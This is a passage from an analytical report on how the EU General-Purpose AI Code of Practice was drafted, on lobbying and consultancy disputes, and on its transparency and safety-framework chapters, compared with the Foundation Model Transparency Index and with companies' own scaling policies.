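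Participants had less opportunity to contribute in meetings than through the questionnaires. Each working group had about 300 members, and MediaLaws reported that only ten people, selected in advance, could speak at each meeting. Everyone else submitted questions beforehand on Slido, an online platform where participants could vote for each other's questions. The AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. People who attended told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials sometimes avoided controversial questions, and that participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

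The AI Office also invited companies that develop general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, because the Code mainly addressed those companies. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as of March 2025, dates the first workshop to 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and the fourth to the week of 24 March 2025. The Commission had promised to be open about these discussions, for example by giving the minutes to all participants.

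### The dispute over access

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation into the drafting. It drew on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers from Google and Microsoft. The groups' main charge about access was that model providers had repeated direct contact with the chairs while civil society had almost none. The reported invitation list for the provider workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, where officials said that only minor changes were still possible, according to one participant. Sources also said that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

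Google had made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers. Judging by the invitation list, little more than 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were developers. But nobody voted on the Code, so headcount mattered less. Thirteen people decided what to write, and an hour of discussion with a developer probably influenced them more than a question that 300 people could vote on.

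Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had engaged "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a Euronews report. His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own rules, which gave providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

A better defence of the workshops is that the Act allows them. Article 56 gives providers a place in the drafting, while civil society and academics only "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise: the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave the companies direct access. The chairs also needed to know what companies could do, and the companies had most of that information. None of this would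 justify withholding the minutes, because the other participants could have used them to check and answer what the companies said.

### The consultancies and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help run the process. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, they handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. The 13 part-time authors faced hundreds of responses, so they may never have seen points that the summaries left out.

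All three organisations had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between EUR 15,000 and EUR 30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. But he considered the ties politically problematic. The investigation gave no example of a summary that distorted a comment.

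In May 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders whose interests could harm their work.

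The complaint has no known public outcome. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described as ongoing in spring 2026, and none of them concerns the consultancy contract. A finding against the Commission would have been embarrassing but not binding, because the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

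### March to July 2025

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre paper, Torchio and Goodger (2025) reported that experts involved in the working groups saw a clear decline in transparency from around the time of the third draft. They still thought that the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) were much harsher in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Ten days before the Code was published, they accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may well have had good sources, but the article is an opinion piece and does not document the meetings.

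Nemitz and Oueslati also explained why companies had so much leverage at this stage. Some officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign, as Meta did early in 2025. The Commission had leverage too, because companies that refused to sign would still be subject to the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to use that leverage and adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, even without the signatures.

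The American government intervened too. In April its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pressing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter but did not pause the rules, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule in August. We don't know whether the letter softened the final Code, because nobody has published the versions the chairs wrote between March and July.

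### Did the drafters exceed the Act?

Some lawyers thought that the experts had written too much into the Code. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, made the fullest case in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), which he wrote about the third draft. A code may explain the duties in the Act, he argued, but may not add to them, and this draft did so in at least three places:

- Providers of models with systemic risk had to obtain external risk assessments before release, whereas Article 55 requires only model evaluation with adversarial testing.
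- Providers had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether other people's datasets came from web crawlers that respected website owners' instructions.
- Providers had to take reasonable steps to stop products built on their models from repeatedly infringing copyright, although EU copyright law makes them responsible only for their own infringements.

Ebers also objected to the procedure. A 2012 regulation governs how European bodies write harmonised standards, but no comparable law covers codes of practice. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as "part of EU law". Ebers expected the court to treat the Code the same way, which would mean the drafting had to meet the requirements of the rule of law. He thought it failed to do so because it had no formal rules, too little time, too many participants, and authors who mostly lacked experience in law or standardisation.

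If the Commission then approved the Code by implementing act, the additions would become law. The EU treaties do not allow an implementing act to amend or supplement legislation, so Ebers concluded that approving the draft unchanged would be unconstitutional.

The main reply is that the Code remains voluntary, so a provider that considers external evaluation unnecessary can decline to sign. The Commission never used its power to approve the Code by implementing act, and has since lost that power. The comparison with harmonised standards is weak because the Code gives no presumption of conformity. Recital 114 of the Act already mentions "internal or independent external testing", so the drafters did not invent the idea of external evaluation.

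This answers the constitutional argument better than the practical one. Recital 114 calls for external testing only "as appropriate". Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would have required providers to involve independent experts, but negotiators dropped that duty, and the Code's drafters restored it in a weaker legal form. A company that does not sign has to justify its alternative to officials who have already accepted the Code's version as adequate. On procedure, Torchio and Goodger reached a conclusion similar to Ebers's and recommended official rules for drafting future codes.

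The Code has also drawn the opposite complaint, that it demands less than the Act. Annex XI requires documentation of a model's energy use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Code unlawfully excuses providers who lack the data, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025). The Commission replied that it could accept or reject the Code as a whole but not amend it. Lagodinsky took the matter to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify its position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

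Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data, but her encouragement had no power to change the Code's text (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). If the Commission is right that it can only judge the Code as a whole, a clause that goes beyond the Act or falls short of it will stay in place unless someone reopens the Code.

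### Capture or expertise

Two theories from political science give different explanations for how the Code turned out. In the theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler developed in 1971, rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, because companies have more at stake in a rule than the public does and more staff to track it. If capture explains the Code, successive drafts should move towards what the companies asked for, especially after private contact with them, and the measures that cost companies most should disappear.

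The other theory concerns expert networks, which the political scientist Peter Haas called "epistemic communities" in 1992. When a problem is new and technical, officials turn to a small group of specialists who already agree on what causes it and what to do about it. If this theory is right, the Code should resemble its authors' earlier work from the first draft onwards, retain their shared ideas even when companies object, and have the same blind spots they do.

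The claim that companies captured the Code fits the copyright chapter best. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would make them prove their compliance. In the third draft, a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright also became a promise of reasonable efforts. The copyright specialists who wrote this chapter had no obvious reason to change their minds within three months. A participant who worked on AI governance told the investigators that companies had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules.

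Later changes went in the same direction. Torchio and Goodger noted that the final text dropped the protection for whistleblowers, and the third draft had already made discrimination an optional risk after Google and Microsoft both asked for this in identical words. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began". Google had an interest in presenting itself as having won concessions before signing, but it agreed with its critics about the direction of the changes.

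A shift towards the companies' position doesn't prove capture, however, because the companies were sometimes legally right. Ebers, who was not writing for them, thought that the copyright measures exceeded the Act even after the chairs had weakened them. Identical wording in two lobby papers shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but it doesn't show why the chairs agreed. A careful drafter who feared a court challenge might have made the same cuts without any lobbying.

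External evaluation is the best evidence for the expert-network theory. Legislators had left it out of the Act's binding text, companies disliked it, and at least one lawyer considered it unlawful, yet it survived in the final Code, with exceptions. If capture alone explained the Code, external evaluation would have been removed. More likely, the people who drafted the safety chapter consistently believed that companies should not be the only ones to test their own models. The final text also dropped the division between mandatory and optional risks that the third draft had kept, which would not be expected if the Code had been drifting steadily towards the companies.

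Some of the evidence fits both theories equally well. The second draft gave more weight to dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight than to harms to fundamental rights. Researchers who study the most advanced models tend to worry most about catastrophes, and companies prefer a shorter list of required tests, so either group could have produced this ranking on its own.

The safety chapter's basic design seems to come from the experts, while the companies had most success in weakening individual duties, above all on copyright. This judgement would be firmer with the drafts from April to July and the notes of the provider workshops. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, urged the AI Office and the Code's authors to explain publicly how they chose which meetings to open and how they handled lobbying. The authors'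 confidentiality declarations prevent them from doing so on their own before July 2030.

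## The Code's transparency chapter and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they tell the public about their main model. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford University assembled the team that created it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The first edition came out in October 2023, and Bommasani later became vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter. The index and the chapter cover many of the same subjects, but the chapter doesn't require companies to publish most of what they record under it.

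### How the index works

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each covering a single fact or small group of facts, such as the energy used to train the model. A developer gets a point for publicly disclosing the information in enough detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the current indicators into three groups: 34 on inputs (data, labour and computing power), 30 on the model itself (its properties, capabilities, risks and release) and 36 on its use (who uses it, for what and under which rules). The score measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company that admits to paying its data workers badly gets the same point as one that reports paying them well.

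For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information on ten companies and let each company contest its scores. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were satisfied by at least one company, so most of the disclosures were feasible for somebody. For the second edition, released in May 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58, largely because companies disclosed information that they had not previously made public.

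Wan and colleagues also cite the older papers that proposed datasheets and model cards among the sources for the index's indicators. This connects those papers to the Code indirectly, through Bommasani.

### The three measures and the form

In the transparency chapter, Nuria Oliver and Bommasani set out one commitment, divided into three measures. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must have documented everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the EU market. They can use another format as long as they include every item. They must also keep the documentation up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's release.

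Measure 1.2 covers who sees the documentation. Signatories publish contact details for requests, and give companies that build on the model the items marked for them without waiting to be asked. They normally answer further questions from these companies within 14 days. The previous version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani), required only that they do so "in a timely manner". The AI Office receives documentation only if it asks, so a completed form can go unread by officials for years. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only items that are strictly necessary for the Office's work.

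Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended changes.

The form has eight parts. Most answers are short, with a recommended length of 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the main steps of training.

| Part of the form | What the signatory records | What companies building on the model receive |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name and versions; proof of authenticity; release dates; any earlier models it modifies | Everything except the proof of authenticity |
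| Model properties | Architecture; key design choices; types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs; number of parameters | Everything except the design choices, with the number of parameters as a range |
| Distribution and licences | Where and how people can get access; licence; other available assets, such as code or data | Ways for them to get access; type of licence; other assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of product; technical means, hardware and software needed | Everything |
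| Training process | Main stages and methods; reasons for key decisions | Nothing |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type; provenance; how the provider obtained and selected it; amount; scope; cleaning and other processing; measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Type, provenance and processing |
| Computing power | Training time; amount of computation; method of measurement | Nothing |
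| Energy | Energy used for training; computation used to run the model on a sample task; methods of measurement | Nothing |

The AI Office can request almost all of this. National authorities, which supervise high-risk products built on the models, get some figures only in rounded form. For example, they see training computation only to the nearest power of ten, while the AI Office can see it to two significant figures.

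### What the form has in common with the index

The next table compares the form with the 2025 indicators on six topics.

| Topic | Indicators in the index | Model Documentation Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The five largest sources of each kind; name of the web crawler and how sites can opt out | Tick-boxes for kinds of source, and a description of how the provider obtained and selected the data | Reduced |
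| Data labour | Workers' pay, location, legal protections and instructions | Methods and resources used to annotate data | Almost absent |
| Computing power | Final training run; all experiments; duration; hardware; supplier; division between teams | Training computation, duration and hardware | Present for training, otherwise absent |
| Energy and environment | Energy, carbon emissions and water | Energy only | Reduced |
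| Evaluations | Tests of capabilities and risks, whether outsiders can repeat them, and overlap between training and test data | None | Absent |
| Downstream use | Amount of use, countries, main business customers and government contracts | Intended uses and the acceptable use policy | Actual use absent |

The third draft of the Code required providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation results and adversarial testing in the form, unless they had already done so in the Model Report. The final Code moved these subjects to Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. The form for an ordinary model has no field for test results, although these were a central part of the model card.

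The main evidence that the index influenced the form is that Bommasani is an author of both, which Wan and colleagues disclose in a footnote. This is the second-best grade of evidence. The chapter cites only the AI Act. Wan and colleagues also state that the Act's transparency requirements incorporated the 2023 index, but they have an interest in that claim and don't point to a provision that came from the index.

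Most of the form's fields would probably exist without the index, because Annexes XI and XII of the Act already list their subjects. The energy section is better evidence of a link. Annex XI lists the model's energy consumption, but for a finished model in use, the form instead has a field for the computation needed to perform a specified task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, on specified hardware. The index has an indicator for the same kind of measurement, called "benchmarked inference" (inference means running a trained model). This item is unusual, so its presence in both documents adds to the evidence from their shared authorship. The researchers wrote the current version of the indicator between January and March 2025, while Bommasani was also working on the third draft of the Code, so ideas may have passed in both directions. However, earlier editions of the index already had a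 group of indicators on inference.

### Energy use, from the third draft to the final text

In the third draft, Oliver and Bommasani asked providers to report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and to explain how they had measured or estimated it. Some developers rent their computers and depend on the owner for this information. A developer that couldn't make an estimate because the owner withheld something critical had to name the type of information it lacked. Signatories also committed to follow any measurement rules the Commission later adopted, so that the figures would be comparable and verifiable.

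The final form keeps the unit, the precision and the explanation, but lets a provider without the necessary information enter "N/A" instead of a figure. It also drops the separate commitment to follow future measurement rules, although under the form, providers still describe their own method only while the Commission has none. Dropping the commitment matters less than adding the "N/A" option, because the Commission's rules would bind providers anyway. Sergey Lagodinsky later challenged exemptions like the "N/A" option as unlawful.

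Since 2025, the index has also let a developer earn the point for energy without giving a number, if it names another company that holds the information. The Code's form requires only the type of missing information, so an official might have to follow up to ask who has the figure.

This allowance did little to raise the scores. Only two of the 13 developers disclosed the energy used in their final training run: IBM and Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses. Ten disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact.

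### From the public to the regulator

The index and the form differ most in who receives the information. A company can earn points in the index only by disclosing information publicly. Under the chapter, it gives the information to the AI Office and its business customers, who must keep it confidential, and signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing some or all of it. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, met none of the index's 34 input indicators in 2025. It could fill in every field of the form and still score zero on inputs the following year if it published none of the answers.

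The safety chapter requires only slightly more public disclosure. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company itself first judges what is necessary, so one that prefers secrecy can easily argue for publishing little.

Oliver and Bommasani had limited room to demand more public disclosure. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little of it from model developers and that the Code couldn't require more than the Act does. A compulsory public form would have greatly strengthened the case of critics such as Martin Ebers, who accused the drafters of exceeding the Act.

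Companies defend confidentiality mainly by citing trade secrets and security. Google told the index team that figures for computation and parameters, combined with a description of the architecture and training data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also warned that details about training data could help someone poison the data by planting material that corrupts a model. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

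A regulator can also use a confidential form to obtain exact numbers that a company would refuse to publish or would publish only as rough figures. If every answer were public, company lawyers would probably make them vaguer, and the AI Office would learn less.

IBM met all 34 input indicators, and Writer disclosed its computing power and costs even though it doesn't release its model's weights. These examples weaken the case for confidentiality because they show that a company can survive disclosure, but they are not conclusive for the largest developers. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose.

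The security argument is also weaker for some facts than for others. Google and Anthropic both publish enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the Index's point for it, although one might expect companies to be most secretive about security. Google says it withholds environmental data because the industry has no standard method of reporting it. The Code's form handles this by having each company describe its method, and a public report could do the same.

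Confidentiality also means that a novelist who suspects a company trained on her books can't ask to see the form, and neither can a researcher who wants to compare the energy use of two models. Publishing the form might not be enough to help them, though. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which Bommasani co-wrote, compares disclosure rules for AI data to nutrition labels and argues that such rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective.

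### The 2025 scores

For the third edition, published in December 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on another six, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The companies could then correct their entries, and these corrections raised the average score by almost ten points.

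The final mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI were last with 14 each. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose information the researchers had no way to find, so the scores also reflect how much effort a company put into taking part.

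The 17-point fall in the mean from 2024 exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter, and added companies with low scores. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

Some of the losses were real reductions in disclosure. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and AI21 Labs published the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed this information a year later. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

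Signatories of the Code scored 45.0 points on average, against 33.8 for the other companies. Signing can't explain much of this gap, because the researchers assessed each company's May 2025 flagship model, and companies prepared their reports in May and June, before the Code was final. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Code had not affected how much companies disclosed. More likely, companies already used to documenting their models found the Code easier to sign.

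The gap also depends heavily on a few companies. Without IBM, it shrinks to about four points. Wan and colleagues count xAI as a signatory, although it signed only the safety chapter. Counting it as a non-signatory for transparency widens the gap to about 19 points. With only 13 companies, neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect of signing.

Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the index by early December 2026. The nearest substitute comes from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-technology company. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested models there for use in public administration, with transparency as one of the criteria. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers turned the Code's transparency chapter and form into 21 questions about topics such as training data and energy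 use, then checked the documentation of 39 models against them. One researcher did most of the scoring. A signatory could do badly on such a test and still comply with the chapter, because it can complete the form without publishing any of it.

### The public summary of training data

Article 53 does require every provider, whether or not it signs the Code, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission issued the compulsory template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, providers must post the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model publicly, by the day the model enters the EU market. For models already on the market, providers have until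 August 2027.

The template is six pages long. Its first section identifies the provider and the model and gives the broad types of training data. The second lists sources under six headings, including public datasets, private datasets, websites the provider crawled, user data and synthetic data (data generated by AI models). The third covers how the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

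Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, proposed a version of this template with the Mozilla Foundation. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso claims three successes. The Commission's notice recognises the same range of interests as the proposal, from copyright and privacy to academic freedom and fair competition. The summary covers every stage of training, including later adjustments to a model's behaviour. The categories of data source also follow those in the proposal.

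Open Future is reporting its own influence here, but its proposal is public, so anyone can compare the categories. Warso devotes most of the article to what the two organisations lost:

- They wanted precise figures for the size and composition of the data, and the template accepts broad ranges.
- They wanted detailed disclosure of licensed data, and the template requires very little.
- They wanted technical specifications of how companies filter, anonymise and label data, and the template accepts general descriptions.

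The clearest example is the list of websites. Open Future and Mozilla proposed listing the top 5% of domains, or the top 100,000, separately for each type of data. The final template requires the top 10% of domains by amount of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". This is a higher percentage than they proposed, but Warso objects that a company could make a single list for all types of data. If most of the data came from text-heavy sites, that list might omit the main sources of images or video.

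Leading companies at first ignored the template. By December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each published a single passage about the training data of their newest models, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces all three. Mistral's appeared under the heading "Information on the data used for training, testing, and validation", the exact title of a part of the Model Documentation Form. The form may have begun to shape what companies publish, although Annex XI uses nearly the same words. Warso and her co-author Paul Keller doubted that full summaries would expose trade secrets, because they believed that all the large developers train on roughly the same public material. They suspected that the companies didn't want to make this obvious.

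A month later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the legal duty. They graded all five on up to 242 points of detail. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information where it should have stated whether it had trained the model on public data.

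The situation changed once the AI Office could impose fines. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 39 summaries, including some from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The timing suggests that the prospect of enforcement persuaded companies that had not acted on the legal duty alone. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, thought that about 20 more models should have had a summary. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

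Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These grades don't prove that the companies broke the law, since Blankvoort and colleagues' method also counts fields that the template makes optional. Some omissions are harder to excuse. For example, many companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so outsiders can't check which pages it contained. The argument over how to rank domains has made no practical difference so far, because the lab found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled.

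## The Code's safety frameworks and the companies' own scaling policies

The Code's safety chapter starts from a type of document that AI companies invented for themselves, while its transparency chapter has roots in university research. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. By late 2025, twelve providers had published such frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

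### A conditional promise

The early policies share the rule that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. The capability might be giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards might be filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft. Anthropic called its steps AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical on several risks and promised to release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were applied. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for the risks it tracked.

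People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still accept a rule that ties safeguards to a capability, because it requires little of a company until a model reaches that capability. The drawback is that the company chooses the capability, the test and the safeguards, and can later change all three.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025 (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, 2025). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, but nobody had the power to enforce this promise.

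The Code's second draft contains better evidence than the final text that company policies and the Seoul commitments influenced the Code. Its drafters, Oliver and colleagues, described "if-then" requirements under which a model with a given capability would need given safeguards. They wanted each signatory to consider other companies' published policies when improving its own framework. They also cited the Seoul commitments by name in a measure requiring companies to disclose whether governments or other outsiders had a say in their decisions to develop or release a model. Measure 1.1 of the final Code keeps this requirement without the citation. The evidence of influence is strongest for that requirement. It is a little weaker for the tiers, since the draft refers to company policies in general and doesn't credit any of them with the idea.

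### The missing number

Campos and his co-authors, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, compared the company policies with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. They found that the policies mostly ignored the existing literature and that no developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would accept. They warned that without such a limit, risk could keep rising as models improved and safeguards fell behind.

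Their own method starts with the limit, which they call a risk tolerance. Ideally, it combines probability and severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a company can set a maximum probability for a specific event, such as "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work. Any two of the tolerance, the danger score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third.

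Some invented figures show how. Suppose that a model with a certain test score would create a 4% chance per year of a serious cyberattack if it had no safeguards, and that the tolerance is 1%. If the safeguards remove a share *s* of the risk, the company needs

4% × (1 − *s*) ≤ 1%, so *s* ≥ 75%.

A company that cannot reach 75% must pause development until it can. Estimating the 4% is the hard part, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods make it difficult to link a test score to real-world harm in this way.

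The researchers also argued that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, limits catastrophic failures in aircraft to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and manufacturers cannot relax that limit for their own planes. Until AI had such a regulator, the researchers wanted companies to publish their own tolerance and consult the public about it.

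The Code's second draft already linked tiers to safeguards two months before their paper came out in February 2025, so the paper can't be the source of that design. It is more useful as a standard for judging the Code, because the drafters could have adopted its main demand and did not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described the use of established risk management in advanced AI as limited.

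### Tiers in the final Code

Under Measure 4.1 of the final text, by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from running out of tiers as its models become most dangerous. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk, a company may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

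The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities or safeguards that users later get around. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

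A fictional company, for example, has to set tiers for biological weapons. It gives biology graduates a written exam on planning an attack, which vetted experts mark. Half use the company's model and half use only a search engine. The company divides the model group's average score by the search engine group's, and sets Tier 1 at a ratio of 1.25, Tier 2 at 2 and Tier 3 at 4. As a safety margin, it treats a tier as reached at 80% of its threshold, so Tier 2 begins in practice at 1.6 and Tier 3 at 3.2.

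The company's new model produces a ratio of 1.7, which is below the nominal threshold for Tier 2, but the margin puts the model in that tier. The model does not reach Tier 3, so at least one tier remains unreached, as Measure 4.1 requires. For Tier 2, the company's framework requires filters that stop at least 95% of expert attempts to extract forbidden help. In the first round, testers get past the filters in 12 of 100 attempts. The risk is therefore unacceptable by the company's own criteria, and Measure 4.2 forbids the company to proceed as planned. The company improves the filters and, as the measure requires, repeats the whole assessment, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. In the second round, testers succeed in 3 of 100 attempts, and the company can release the model.

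The company must defend the decision in its Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification, including the 80% margin. The company must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, such as a new trick that gets past the filters in more than 5% of attempts, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. If one of the listed conditions later occurs, the company must update the report.

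If the company had instead set Tier 2 at a ratio of 3, with the same margin, the tier would begin at 2.4. The model would stay in Tier 1, and the company could release it without the new filters. Measure 4.1 does not establish whether 2 or 3 is the right threshold, and the Code does not provide a starting figure. The company has to justify its choice, and the AI Office can dispute it.

### What the drafters changed

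The first draft also required a framework, but scattered the details across the text. It required each Model Report to match the documents the company had used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents objected that company lawyers would then want to approve any research into risks before staff could begin it. Oliver and colleagues accepted this objection and asked for the company's reasoning instead.

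The table compares the second draft with the final Code.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | An "unacceptable" tier for every risk | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached |
| Comparison between companies | A fixed, comparable scale where possible | No common scale |
| Forecasts | Estimated timelines for every tier not yet reached, with milestones along the way | Estimated timelines for passing the highest tier reached so far |
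| Deadline for the framework | Before the final training run | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Stopping | The company describes the conditions under which it will not proceed | The company proceeds only if it has found the risks acceptable |
| Standard for safeguards | State of the art | "Appropriate" |
| Numerical targets | Many, such as an unacceptable tier for 100% of identified risks | None |

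The numerical targets disappeared first. In the third draft's section on drafting principles, Oliver, Bommasani and the other chairs and vice-chairs advised participants not to expect any in the final version. Most of the targets only measured whether a company had filled in a section, so removing them probably did little harm.

The common scale is a greater loss, because officials could have used it to compare two companies' biological-weapons tiers and ask why one company tolerated more risk than the other. The second draft also mentioned future guidance from the AI Office on the level of risk companies should treat as unacceptable. The Office may still issue guidance under the final Code, but the measure on tiers no longer mentions any.

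The final Code is stricter than the second draft about when a company must stop. The second draft required each company to write its own conditions for not proceeding, while Measure 4.2 of the final Code applies the same prohibition to every signatory.

### What the law added, and what it left to companies

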